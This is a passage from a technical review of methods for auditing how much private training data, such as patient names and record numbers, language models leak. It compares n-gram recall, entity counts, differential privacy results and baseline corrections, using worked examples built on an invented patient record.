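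Annotators also have to decide how indirect an identifier can be. In the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a collection of 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they separated direct identifiers, which point to one person on their own, from quasi-identifiers, which may do so in combination. Whether quasi-identifiers count can change the result more than the choice of n. In one of Zhao and Field's tests, a model was given three real cases and then wrote a new one. The share of outputs containing a private detail from the three cases was 3.25% when only direct identifiers counted and 27.31% when quasi-identifiers counted too.

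Hand annotation is slow, so auditors often use pattern rules for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and dates. Szep and colleagues call names the most varied and least structured kind of personal detail. They marked the identifiers in their Munich discharge summaries using pattern rules, a language model and a manual check.

The usual tool for finding names is a recogniser, a model trained to mark people, places and organisations in running text. Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, ran one from the software library spaCy over case notes from a county's child protection service. Their other collection, the hospital notes of the MIMIC-III database, needed no recogniser because its curators had already replaced the identifiers with placeholders such as "Hospital1 18". Placeholders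 are easy to find exactly, but a model may reproduce them for reasons that don't apply to names, since the word "hospital" and the numbers recur throughout the collection.

No standard list covers everything a patient would want kept private. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) counts 3,192 instances of protected health information in 10,000 outputs of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It also reports 128 sensitive items, found by reading through outputs, that fall outside the standard list, including diagnoses, family relationships and treatment details. The standard list can also be too broad. Names account for 901 of the 3,192 instances, and the paper's example of a name is a doctor's signature, which exposes the doctor's name but not a patient's.

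The score is more useful when reported separately for each type of span. Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning on synthetic financial documents made every type of personal detail easier to extract. On real records, fine-tuning sometimes made dates and postal codes harder to extract than from the base model, while names remained at risk. A single average would have combined the reduced extraction of guessable details with the leak of names.

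### Missed and wrong labels

Suppose a recogniser finds a share c of the true spans, and the model leaks a share p_found of those and a share p_missed of the rest. Then

true leakage = c × p_found + (1 − c) × p_missed,

but the auditor sees only p_found. If the recogniser finds 900 of 1,000 names, and the model leaks 2% of the names it found and 10% of those it missed, the true figure is 2.8% and the auditor reports 2%. If the model leaked both groups equally, the missed names would not bias the percentage, though they would still lower the count.

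The names a recogniser misses are unlikely to leak at the same rate as those it finds. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) note in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* that recognisers tend to miss misspelt and foreign names. A model can't predict such unusual strings from other records, so it has to memorise them. The error therefore probably makes leakage look smaller than it is. Boutet and colleagues add that when an organisation uses a recogniser to protect its records, every missed name is left unprotected and is also left out of the privacy score.

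The worst case is when an organisation uses the same recogniser to redact its records before training and to audit the model afterwards. Redaction removes every name the recogniser can detect, so the audit finds almost nothing and misses the names that remained in the training data. Zhao and Field avoided this by always scoring against hand annotation. In one version of their method, the model was prevented from generating any string on a list of private strings. With a list made by hand, no output contained a private detail. With a list made by Presidio, Microsoft's recogniser, 0.77% of outputs did. If they had also scored the outputs using Presidio's labels, they would presumably have missed most of those leaks.

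Wrong labels put standard wording back into the score. If a recogniser marks "Patient Mariska Okafor" as the name, the record has eight 2-grams inside spans instead of seven. Output A matches the extra one ("Patient · Mar") and scores 1/8, while output B drops to 7/8. The error is larger under the whole-span rule, where output B scores 1/2 because it never uses "Patient" before the name and so gets no credit for the name. If a recogniser marks an ordinary word as a name, almost any fluent output will contain that word, and the score will rise without any leak.

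An auditor can read a random sample of records, count the spans the program missed and the ones it wrongly marked, and publish the estimated error rates with the score.

### Counting entities

Several studies skip n-grams and count entities, meaning distinct names, numbers, places and similar items. Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTextEval*, a toolkit for evaluating machine-written text, define the entity leakage percentage as

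P_entities = (entities from the training data that appear in the output / all entities in the training data) × 100.

This is the whole-span rule applied to a whole training set, with each distinct entity counted once. The toolkit also measures how often an entity comes out with the words around it:

P_context(k) is the percentage of occurrences of an entity in the training data, each taken with k tokens of context, that reappear in the output.

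This measure counts each occurrence separately, so a name that appears in 30 notes counts 30 times. The context must match exactly, so the measure is strict in the same way as the touching rule. Output B leaks both of Okafor's entities, so its entity leakage is 100%, but its context leakage at k = 1 is 0%. In the record, "Patient" comes before the name and "number" before the digits, while output B has "to" and "File".

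Zhao and Field add the share of outputs that contain at least one private entity. This share can differ greatly from entity leakage. If a model trained on 5,000 names writes the same name in each of 1,000 outputs, the share is 100% but entity leakage is only 0.02%. Both figures are needed to show that one person is severely exposed and the others are not exposed at all.

Entity leakage also depends on how much text is generated and which entities are counted, so figures from different studies can be incomparable even on the same data. *SynthTextEval* reports that 48.5% of the personal details in the European court cases reappeared in the output of a model trained under differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. Zhao and Field report 0.73% for a model trained on the same collection under the same nominal privacy setting. They counted only direct identifiers,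 which must account for part of the gap. The court cases are also public, so a base model's pretraining data may have included some of them.

### Entity counts with and without differential privacy

Entity counting became prominent partly because an earlier test seemed unreliable. That test plants invented identifiers in the training data and checks how probable the model finds them. In 2024, Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues found that its results were unstable and depended heavily on which alternatives they compared the planted strings with. They therefore counted real entities as well. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the hospital notes and the child protection notes, with and without differential privacy, and generated synthetic notes from each version. They then counted the distinct contexts, of one to four words, in which a real entity reappeared:

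| Training | Hospital notes | Child protection notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16,271 | 4,970 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 10,312 | 1,555 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | 8,934 | 1,434 |

A lower ε, the "privacy budget", means stricter protection. At ε = 8 the count fell by 37% for the hospital notes and by 69% for the child protection notes, but thousands of contexts still reappeared, and halving ε removed few more. The researchers followed eight names from the child protection files by hand, and most appeared less often in the private model's output than in the real notes, though two did not always. Without differential privacy, some names appeared more often than in the real notes.

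Their main explanation is that a full name may occur in one file while its tokens occur in many, because people share first names and surnames. The model can learn each token from many records, so limiting the influence of any one record does little to prevent that. Some of the names may also have been in the base model's training data. The raw counts can't separate these causes from memorisation of a particular note, because that would need a reference model.

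Later work found smaller effects. In *SynthTextEval*, differential privacy at ε = 8 lowered entity leakage from 4.8% to 3.8% on hospital notes and from 50.3% to 48.5% on the court cases. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned three models to write a clinical note from a list of key phrases, then prompted them with phrases, with identifiers removed, from each of the 1,304 real notes. With up to 100 phrases from each of two extraction programs, Llama 3.1 reproduced a protected detail from the corresponding note in 27 cases at ε = 1, 32 at ε = 4, 30 at ε = 8 and 29 without differential privacy. For GPT-2 Large, the corresponding counts were 15, 20, 28 and 49.

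Sarkar and colleagues conclude that much of this leakage comes from fine-tuning itself and that differential privacy doesn't fully remove it. Their data are also consistent with guessing, since the protected categories include guessable details such as ages, dates and cities, and guessing would produce a count that barely changes between strict protection and none. Every model they compared had been fine-tuned on the notes, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Running the base model on the same prompts would show how many of the 27 cases were lucky guesses. The count could also be too low, because they compared each synthetic note only with its own source and so missed any details of other patients.

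### Names and what they are attached to

A name on its own often discloses little. If a model writes "Mariska Okafor" in an invented story, a reader learns only that the name exists. *SynthTextEval* notes that leaking a judge's name from a court case may be acceptable, while leaking a patient's name from a clinical note is not. Its toolkit therefore lets a specialist view the real texts that contain a leaked entity and decide whether the leak matters.

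A name on its own may or may not be harmless, depending on the collection. If readers know that a model was trained only on child protection files, a rare name in its output suggests that the family has a file. Boutet and colleagues apply this reasoning to hospital data and treat a patient's presence as revealed once the model produces any of that patient's identifiers.

More often the harm comes from the link between a name and a private fact. Sarkar and colleagues describe an insurance broker who already knows that Mr. X was in hospital on a particular date. If a synthetic note repeats his name and that date and also mentions Alzheimer's disease, the broker can tell that the note is about Mr. X and learn of a diagnosis that could raise his premiums.

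Sensitive n-gram recall doesn't measure whether an output links a sensitive detail to the right person. Suppose the auditor also marks "chest pain" in Okafor's record as sensitive, which adds one 2-gram, and the model produces a third output, C: "Mariska Okafor came in with chest pain". Output A now scores 1/8 for a symptom it doesn't link to any real person. Output B scores 7/8 and output C 6/8, although only output C discloses anything about Okafor's health.

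One remedy is to pair each person in a record with each private fact about them, and count a pair as leaked only if both parts appear in the same output. Outputs A and B then score 0/1 and output C scores 1/1. "Mariska Okafor's neighbour had chest pain" would also score 1/1, even though the chest pain isn't hers, so someone should read the matches.

Another way is to ask the model for the fact directly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached a made-up patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, to each of several published clinical cases and trained models to give the diagnosis from the case description. As in their test with job applicants, they then removed the description and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. A diagnosis like "asthma" appears in many records, so it would add almost nothing to an n-gram overlap score, but it is a disclosure when the model gives it in answer to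 this question. They scored the answers by the probability the models gave them, which detects weaker memorisation than checking generated text does.

### Details that belong to one person

Marking names and numbers misses details that identify someone because they occur in only one person's records. To find these, Inan and colleagues take each sequence that a model predicts correctly and record how often it occurs in the training data and how many users wrote it. If someone puts their home address in 50 emails, it has a total count of 50 but a user count of one, and a filter based on total counts would pass it as common wording. A high user count gives what they call plausible deniability, because the model could have learned the sequence from any of those users.

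The same count separates patients' names from staff names. A doctor's name appears in many patients' notes and has a high user count, while a patient's name usually has a user count of one, even if the hospital holds ten notes about that patient. Counting records instead would blur this difference. But the filter also removes real identifiers that people share. If another patient is called Mariska, two of the seven sensitive 2-grams in Okafor's record ("Mar · isk" and "isk · a") belong to two people, and only five remain.

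A sequence can be unique to one user and still be harmless. Inan and colleagues trained a small language model on posts from the discussion site Reddit, and it correctly predicted 3,757 sequences that each came from a single user. Most of the long sequences came from automated accounts. One was part of a notice that a single bot had published 5,377 times to say that a post had been removed.

Models can also predict unique sequences without having trained on them. In a second experiment, a larger model fine-tuned on Reddit posts predicted 333,099 unique sequences, and its base model predicted 115,920, about a third as many. The researchers explain that splitting rare words into pieces creates a huge number of token sequences that happen to occur once, and that models of this type are good at copying from the text they have just read. The researchers therefore discount sequences that a public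 model predicts about as easily.

Boutet and colleagues apply the idea to medical text, counting words instead of tokens. They call a word an indirect identifier if it occurs in only one patient's reports. In a collection of English discharge summaries, 60% of the distinct words were indirect identifiers, although they made up less than 3% of all the words in the reports. Half of the patients had more than 20 such identifiers. Many of these words are ordinary medical vocabulary. The paper gives the example of "vertebra", which would single out a patient if nobody else's reports contained it.

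Removing names leaves these words in place. The researchers replaced the direct identifiers in the training text with an "X" and trained models to fill in blanked-out words. They then guessed which patients had been in the training data by counting how many of each patient's unique words the model produced. This still identified about 27% of the patients in the largest model's training data, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the patients outside it.

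The number of indirect identifiers per patient roughly doubled when Boutet and colleagues moved from single words to word pairs, and longer sequences added little. Pairs catch combinations of common words that only one patient's notes contain, such as an ordinary occupation next to an uncommon hobby. The paper doesn't explain why the number levelled off after pairs. A plain count should keep rising with sequence length, because any sequence that includes a unique word is itself unique, so a unique word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two unique pairs and three unique triples. The plateau may reflect how the researchers counted overlapping sequences.

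Uniqueness also depends on the size of the collection. The discharge summaries came from about 800 patients, and many words that occur once among 800 people would occur several times among 80,000. An auditor with a small training set will therefore count some details as unique that would not identify a patient in the wider population. Requiring a word to occur in at least three patients' records to count as safe, instead of two, makes the list of indirect identifiers longer still.

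## Why short n-grams overstate leakage

A match of one, two or three tokens is weak evidence that a model has disclosed anything. Short n-grams from a private record also occur in other people's names, ordinary medical English and hospital templates, so a model can write them without having memorised the record. No published study seems to score the same private records at several values of n, which would show directly how much short n-grams overstate leakage. The evidence instead comes from arithmetic and from studies that measured chance matches in other ways, several of them on pretraining data, the huge public corpora used to train base models.

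### Fragments of names and numbers

The tokens that make up a rare name are also common in other words. "Mar" may begin Marek, Marburg or Martinez, so at n = 1 any of these names can produce a match. This is how output A matched two of the nine sensitive tokens in Okafor's record.

At n = 2 or 3, neighbouring pieces have to match, but a whole first name may be only three tokens long. Suppose the model produces an output D: "The patients were Mariska Visser and Chidi Okafor, and the file was 44 09 71." It names two other people and gives a different record number. These are the sensitive recall scores, counting n-grams that lie wholly inside the name or the number:

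| n | Output A (another patient) | Output D (parts of the name, wrong number) | Output B (full name and number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| 2 | 0/7 | 4/7 | 7/7 |
| 3 | 0/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| 4 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

At n = 1, output D scores as high as output B, which discloses everything. Its score reaches 0 only at n = 4, because the first name and the surname have three tokens each and other people can share either one, whereas every 4-gram in the name includes tokens from both. Output D is contrived, but a thousand ordinary outputs will together contain most of these pieces.

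*Fragments to Facts* (2025) reports single-token overlap for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model prompted with ten-word openings from 200 training samples. The score is the share of generated tokens that occur anywhere in the true continuation, which the paper calls recall, although it is strictly a precision. It rose from 0.255 after one epoch to 0.423 after ten, while the number of tokens that were wrong when compared position by position fell only from 31.9 to 29.1. Much of the 0.255 could be words like "the" and "of", and only a score for the base model would show how much.

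### Tokenisers and languages

If a tokeniser produces t tokens per word on average, an n-gram covers about n/t words. If a tokeniser splits "antibiotics" into four pieces, that one ordinary word is a 4-gram, and any output that mentions antibiotics has a match at n = 4 if the word appears in the training data.

The effect is larger for numbers. Suppose a record number is 4827193 and a model writes 500 random seven-digit numbers. If the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the record number has five 3-grams (482, 827, 271, 719 and 193). Each has a 92% chance of appearing somewhere in the output, so expected 3-gram recall is about 0.92. If the tokeniser makes groups of up to three digits, the only 3-gram is the whole number, and expected recall for the same record and output is 0.00005.

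An auditor can compare two models by recounting their outputs with a single tokeniser, but this doesn't remove every difference, because a model's own tokeniser also affects what it memorises. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, models with larger subword vocabularies reproduce their training data more often.

Language also affects the length of chance matches. Barmina and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each test sentence shared with a pretraining corpus, using only sentences that did not occur whole in it. Everyday English sentences of about 12 tokens shared a run of 6.6 tokens on average with a corpus of 464 billion tokens. Everyday Danish sentences of about 13 tokens shared 7.6 tokens on average with a corpus of only 7 billion. A much smaller corpus should give shorter chance matches, but the Danish matches were longer, probably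 because the researchers counted length in Llama 2 tokens, and that tokeniser, built mainly for English, breaks Danish words into more pieces.

Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026), in *The Model's Language Matters*, compared four languages on medical text. They took 10,000 texts from a translated medical corpus, fine-tuned a different small GPT-2-style model for each language, prompted each model with the start of training texts, and counted the distinct exact or near-exact passages it produced. They did not measure n-gram recall. They used average word length as a rough indicator of how much a tokeniser splits words, and calculated redundancy, a measure of how well neighbouring words predict each other.

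| Language | Distinct passages, five-word prompt | Average word length (letters) | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | under 1,000 | 5.42 | 6.80 |
| French | about 1,200 | 4.81 | 7.39 |
| Spanish | over 6,000 | 5.08 | 7.02 |
| Italian | over 8,000 | 5.55 | 7.79 |

With longer prompts, the Italian count passed 13,000, while the French count reached only 2,700. Mishra and colleagues attribute the Italian result to long words and high redundancy. The other three languages don't fit this explanation well. French is more redundant than Spanish but gave far fewer passages, and English words are longer than Spanish ones. Each language also had its own model and tokeniser, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the model.

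The extraction counts also have no baseline, because nobody counted the passages that the models would have produced before fine-tuning. When the researchers compared models trained with and without each text, Spanish had the least memorisation of the four, with more than 95% of texts scoring below 0.02. That test used a different type of model, trained to sort texts by length, so it does not refute the extraction result, but it is a reason to doubt that all 6,000 Spanish passages were memorised.

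Szep and colleagues avoided the problem of separate models by fine-tuning one multilingual Llama model on synthetic financial documents in seven languages. English and Spanish names were easier to extract than German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. Italian was among the least exposed languages here, although it was the most exposed in the other study.

### Stock phrases and ordinary language

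Whole phrases also match by chance. None of the English sentences that Barmina and colleagues tested occurred in the corpus, but on average the corpus contained more than half of each sentence as one unbroken run. The longest chance match across all their test sentences was 49 tokens, though fewer than 1% of the sentences written in a style close to the training data had a match of 20 tokens or more.

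Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The model reproduced 10-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as continuations from inside it, so roughly a quarter of its 10-token successes on training data might have happened without memorisation. For 50-token continuations, it reproduced 0.02% of those from outside the training data and 0.74% of those from inside, a ratio of about 3%.

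*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in four earlier models. For n ≥ 5, most of the n-grams they generated did not occur in their training data, but the share of new n-grams fell as n decreased. Even when a model generates new text, that text consists largely of short sequences from its training data.

Shared subject matter can raise the score in the same way. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested a multilingual model on 965 documents from its pretraining data. It used a score based on overlapping word and character n-grams, along with a count of the edits needed to turn the output into the original. These tests flagged 51 documents, of which 23 were parallel translations and 13 were code. Four were short texts of about 75 words, in Bosnian, Slovak, German and Romanian. The developers read these four and concluded that the outputs were on the same topic as the originals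 but not copies.

Private records are more uniform than web text, so these effects are probably stronger in them. Two discharge summaries for chest pain share headings, drug names, doses and stock sentences. Every note may also end with the same signature line, such as the "signed by: Dr." in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. Such boilerplate can make up an entire 30-token match, let alone a 3-token one.

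### More output, more matches

Suppose the model writes a particular n-gram at a rate of p per position, whether or not it has memorised any record. As with pooled outputs, it appears at least once in M positions with probability

1 − (1 − p)^M.

For p = 1/1,000, the probability that an n-gram appears in the output at least once is 0.39 when M = 500 and 0.99 when M = 5,000. The expected recall of a record is the average of this probability over the record's n-grams, so it approaches 1 as the auditor samples more text, even if the model was never trained on the record. Raising n makes p smaller, but a large enough sample offsets this. For p = 1/10,000,000, the probability is 0.73 with 13 million tokens of output.

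The formula treats positions as independent, but in practice matches cluster. Barmina and colleagues found a match of at least 50 tokens in 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs prompted with the start of a training document. If the ten outputs per prompt had been independent, 61% to 77% of prompts would have produced at least one such match. The observed share was 21% to 36%, because some prompts led to copying repeatedly and others rarely did. The formula is therefore better treated as an upper estimate when an auditor knows only the average rate.

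Comparing each output with more records produces more chance matches, just as sampling more text does. This can inflate the share of outputs with at least one private entity that Zhao and Field report, because they check each output against the whole fine-tuning set. If that set has 5,000 entities and each appears by chance in one output in 10,000, then 39% of outputs will contain at least one. Their entities were mostly longer than a single token, which lowers the chance rate, but a list that includes common first names or cities could easily reach one in 10,000.

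*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) points out that an attacker who samples more text from a model gets more genuine personal details, but that these make up a smaller share of the details generated. An auditor who checks outputs against the records and reports only recall won't see this drop in precision.

### Subtracting a baseline

The most direct remedy is to measure the chance matches and subtract them:

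corrected recall = recall of the fine-tuned model − recall of a reference.

The fine-tuned and reference scores have to use the same prompts, decoding settings and amount of output. The usual reference is the base model before fine-tuning. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's. This matters because the base models from different families differed in how well they could guess cities and email addresses, though they were closer on dates of birth. Without the subtraction, a comparison of fine-tuned models would count these differences as leakage.

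Subtracting the base model's score can change the conclusion on hospital records. Szep and colleagues compared outputs with every name in their discharge summaries, not only the name that came next. The base version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had not been trained on the files, produced 1,940 matches covering 719 distinct names. After fine-tuning, it produced 1,604 matches covering 1,334 distinct names. Subtracting the base score therefore gives a fall of 336 in total matches but a rise of 615 in distinct names. Repeated fine-tuning runs also varied widely, with a mean of 1,562 matches and a standard deviation of 1,073, so a single run can't show whether fine-tuning this model increased leakage on this measure. For Qwen3 1.7B, by contrast, both counts roughly tripled after fine-tuning.

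A base model is a poor reference for templates and house style. As Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain, it corrects for grammar, common phrases and general knowledge, but not for what the model learned from the fine-tuning task. A model that has learned the task will seem to have memorised even text it has never seen. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes output A, which has 9 of the 17 2-grams in Okafor's record, and the base model, which doesn't know the hospital's template, produces 2 of them. The corrected recall is (9 − 2)/17 = 0.41, although output A discloses nothing about Okafor.

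Two other reference scores account for this. An auditor can hold some records out of training and score the fine-tuned model on them, or fine-tune a second model on other records and score it on the audited records. In the example, a model fine-tuned on other patients' notes would also have learned the template. If it also scored 9/17, the corrected recall would be 0.

Held-out records need no second training run, but they give only an average reference, since each has its own wording. A second model gives a reference for each record. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train two models on random halves of the data, and the expected difference in the probability the models assign to a text equals the effect of including it in training. One pair of models gives a noisy estimate of this effect, so the difference for one patient's record is less reliable than the average over many. With either reference,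 the auditor should split the data by patient. If another of Okafor's notes is on the other side of the split, her name will raise the reference score, and subtracting that score will hide a real leak.

Records also differ in how hard they are to guess. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted 100 fictional patients, each with an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib", among 5,000 synthetic medical records and repeated each patient between 1 and 64 times. They measured how predictable the drug names were to the model, not n-gram overlap. The drug names of the 20 patients repeated 32 times were less predictable than the others even to the untrained model, so Zhao and colleagues compared each group with the untrained model's result for the same group. Invented drug names would also be a problem for 1-gram recall, since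 "Mabsartinib" ends like the real drug imatinib and may share tokens with it.

Another method removes guessable details instead of subtracting a score. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* excludes every personal detail that appears in 13 million tokens sampled from a public model. Ordinary fine-tuned models still leaked details many tokens long, but models fine-tuned under differential privacy did not. The drawback is that if a patient's name appears even once in the sample, the audit ignores it, however often the fine-tuned model writes it.

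Subtraction also stops working when the reference score is close to 1. Suppose the reference writes an n-gram at a rate of 1/1,000 and memorisation makes the fine-tuned model ten times as likely to write it:

| Positions sampled | Reference | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With 5,000 positions, both models produce the n-gram almost every time, so the subtraction does not show the tenfold increase. Short n-grams reach this point with fewer positions than long ones. An auditor who samples a lot of text and corrects 1-gram recall this way may find almost no leakage, whatever the model has memorised.

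### The prior-aware test

Tiwari and colleagues get a baseline from the fine-tuned or pretrained model itself, so they don't need a second one. Their metric labels a continuation s of an opening p as memorised if it passes two tests:

1. P(s | p) is above a threshold, which they set at 0.01 for continuations of 4 tokens and 0.0001 for 50 tokens. At 0.01, someone would need about 100 attempts on average to get the continuation.
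2. P(s | p) / P(s) is above a second threshold. This ratio is the bracketed factor in their version of Bayes' rule.

They estimate P(s) by giving the model 5,000 other openings, drawn at random from the training data, and averaging the probability of s after each. They set the second threshold by computing the ratio for continuations that any language model can easily predict, and they recompute it for every model.

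The results on the pretraining data of LLaMA and OPT, two families of open models, were most striking for short continuations. As many as 90% of the 4-token names of people, places and organisations that passed the first test failed the second. One such name was "Leon Jaworski", the Watergate special prosecutor, which had a ratio of 3.0 after the words "special prosecutor". "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358 after "misguided members of the". Even in a set of 50-token continuations that each occur only once in the training corpus, about 40% of those that passed the first test failed the second.

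To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model without each of 50 passages in turn and compared the ratio with the measured effect of removing the passage. The correlation was 0.71, which is good enough for ranking continuations by how suspicious they are, but the ratio still doesn't measure how much the model memorised.

On clinical notes, the metric can usefully score a patient's surname much higher than the name of a doctor who signs many notes. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the surname a probability of 0.3 after the start of the patient's note and 0.00001 after other notes, a ratio of 30,000. If the doctor's name has the same 0.3 but a probability of 0.02 elsewhere, its ratio is 15. But the metric can fail for a patient with hundreds of notes. If the model has memorised the surname so thoroughly that it has a probability of 0.01 after unrelated openings, the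 ratio is only 30, and a high threshold would class a serious leak as common wording.

Tiwari and colleagues note that repetitive collections raise P(s) and lower every ratio. A threshold set on web text could therefore miss leaks in templated notes. They also note that they tested only pretrained models. Further training changes which openings are typical, so drawing openings from the original corpus could then give a misleading P(s). For a model fine-tuned on a hospital's notes, the natural choice is to draw openings from those notes, but they didn't test this.

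### Counting words and dropping common n-grams

Counting words instead of tokens removes matches on fragments. "Marek" no longer matches "Mariska", and "antibiotics" counts once however the tokeniser splits it. Whole names can still match by chance. Output D contains both "Mariska" and "Okafor", so it would score 2/2 on the name if single words were counted. Word 2-grams reduce this score to 0. When Boutet and colleagues extended their protection method from single words to three-word sequences, the balance between privacy and usefulness followed a similar trend, so the choice of n may matter less when counting words than when counting tokens. However, they tested a model that fills in blanks and did not measure n-gram recall.

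Measuring n-grams in words also causes problems. German compounds are single words, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, and an email address may count as one word or five depending on how the program treats punctuation.

Dropping n-grams that are common in the collection, as Inan and colleagues do, works well on boilerplate. At n = 1 it also removes nearly everything else, because tokens like "Mar", "isk" and "44" appear in many records of a large collection, and recall is undefined for a record with no n-grams left. Filtering by frequency can therefore supplement a longer n, but it can't make single tokens informative.

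The result also depends on how the auditor defines "common". Barmina and colleagues found that 41.4% of unprompted outputs from OLMo 3, an open model, contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. The figure fell to 30.0% when they counted only passages whose first 50 tokens occur fewer than ten times in the model's pretraining data, and to 0.4% when they required those tokens to occur exactly once. The pretraining data often holds several near-identical copies of a document side by side, so hardly any passage is unique. Hospital systems that copy yesterday's note into today's would create the same problem.

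### Requiring a minimum length

Barmina and colleagues sum up their comparison of ordinary prompts with prefixes in a score for the model's propensity to copy:

copying without extraction prompts / (copying without extraction prompts + copying with them).

A score of 0.5 means that the model copies equally in both settings. One of the models, DFM Decoder, scored 0.606 with everyday English sentences as prompts, based on the share of outputs that occur in full in the pretraining data, so it seemed to copy more with these ordinary prompts. But most of those outputs were short, like "Thank you!". When the researchers counted only full matches of at least 50 tokens, the score was 0.

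They then checked three explanations for matches other than memorisation, namely chance, code and duplicated text, with a stricter definition for each. This table shows the share of outputs that contain a match under each definition, for OLMo 3 and for Comma, a smaller open model:

| Definition of a match | Comma, no prompt | OLMo 3, no prompt | OLMo 3, everyday sentence | OLMo 3, start of a training document |
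|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 tokens | 67.2% | 84.3% | 8.9% | 46.0% |
| At least 50 tokens | 17.7% | 41.4% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| At least 50 tokens, leaving out code-like outputs | 10.7% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| At least 50 tokens, fewer than ten copies in the corpus | 12.0% | 30.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

(The last row includes code.) Going from 20 to 50 tokens cuts the figures by 50% to 90%. Leaving out code matters most for OLMo 3 without a prompt, where 82% of the outputs looked like code. Under all four definitions, everyday sentences lead to the least copying, and outputs without a prompt contain at least as much copied text as outputs prompted with training documents. These differences are therefore unlikely to come from chance matches alone.

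All these figures come from pretraining data. A collection of a few thousand records gives far fewer chance matches at any given length, so it doesn't need a 50-token minimum. Barmina and colleagues took their 50-token threshold from earlier work and note that they did not calibrate it on matched text from outside the training data.

An auditor with private records can do that calibration by scoring the sensitive spans of held-out records at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the same volume of output as in the real test, and choosing the smallest n at which they almost never match. If held-out recall is 0.60, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.001 at n = 1 to 4, then a recall of 0.05 on the training records is no evidence of leakage at n = 1 or n = 2, is slight evidence at n = 3, and is fifty times the held-out recall at n = 4. The right n differs between names and record numbers, and between tokenisers, so the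 auditor has to repeat the calibration for each.

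## Why long n-grams understate leakage

Calibrating n on held-out records guards against chance matches, but it does not show when n is too long. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of calibration into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They score passages the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training cutoff, and call a training passage memorised only if its score beats a threshold set from those scores. The test limits the false positive rate to a chosen level but, as they point out, does not limit false negatives, so a passage that fails may still be memorised.

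Long n-grams produce false negatives for three reasons. Most names and identifiers are shorter than n, one wrong token prevents a match on every n-gram that contains it, and a model can disclose a fact without repeating the training text's wording.

### Identifiers shorter than n

Mariska Okafor's record is only 18 tokens long, so it contains no 30-grams. Even in a longer record, her name and number would be left out of the denominator if the auditor counted only n-grams inside sensitive spans, because both are shorter than 30 tokens. Counting every n-gram that overlaps a sensitive span would include them, but a 30-gram containing her full six-token name also contains 24 other tokens, which must match too. Output B would therefore score 0 even though it contains her name and number, because it puts them in a new sentence.

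Some of the most sensitive facts are short. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' clinical cases, the secret was only a diagnosis, so a search for 30-token stretches of the case would miss an answer that revealed it.

Many records are also short. The drug-safety reports in Savine's study left only about 18 tokens each to score, too few for a single 20-gram.

### One wrong token

Suppose a model reproduces a 20-token passage but gets the tenth token wrong. At n = 4, the passage has 17 n-grams, and 13 still match because only four contain token 10. At n = 10, it has 11 n-grams, and only the one covering tokens 11 to 20 matches. At n = 11 and above, none match, and a test that requires an exact copy of the passage also fails, although 19 of the 20 tokens are right.

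With two wrong tokens, at positions 7 and 14, recall falls faster:

| n | Recall, token 10 wrong | Recall, tokens 7 and 14 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 17/19 = 0.89 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| 4 | 13/17 = 0.76 | 9/17 = 0.53 |
| 6 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| 8 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 0/13 = 0 |
| 10 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 0/11 = 0 |

A passage of T tokens contains T − n + 1 n-grams, and one wrong token well inside it breaks n of them. Raising n therefore increases the number broken and reduces the total. Errors near the edges break fewer n-grams. If only the last token is wrong, the passage loses one, whatever n is. An extra token inserted well inside the passage breaks n − 1 n-grams, almost as many as a wrong token does.

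An n-gram matches only if all n of its tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, each n-gram matches with probability p^n, so expected recall is also p^n.

| Probability that each token is right | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

An auditor who reported 30-gram recall for a model that gets nine tokens in ten right would put the leak at 4%.

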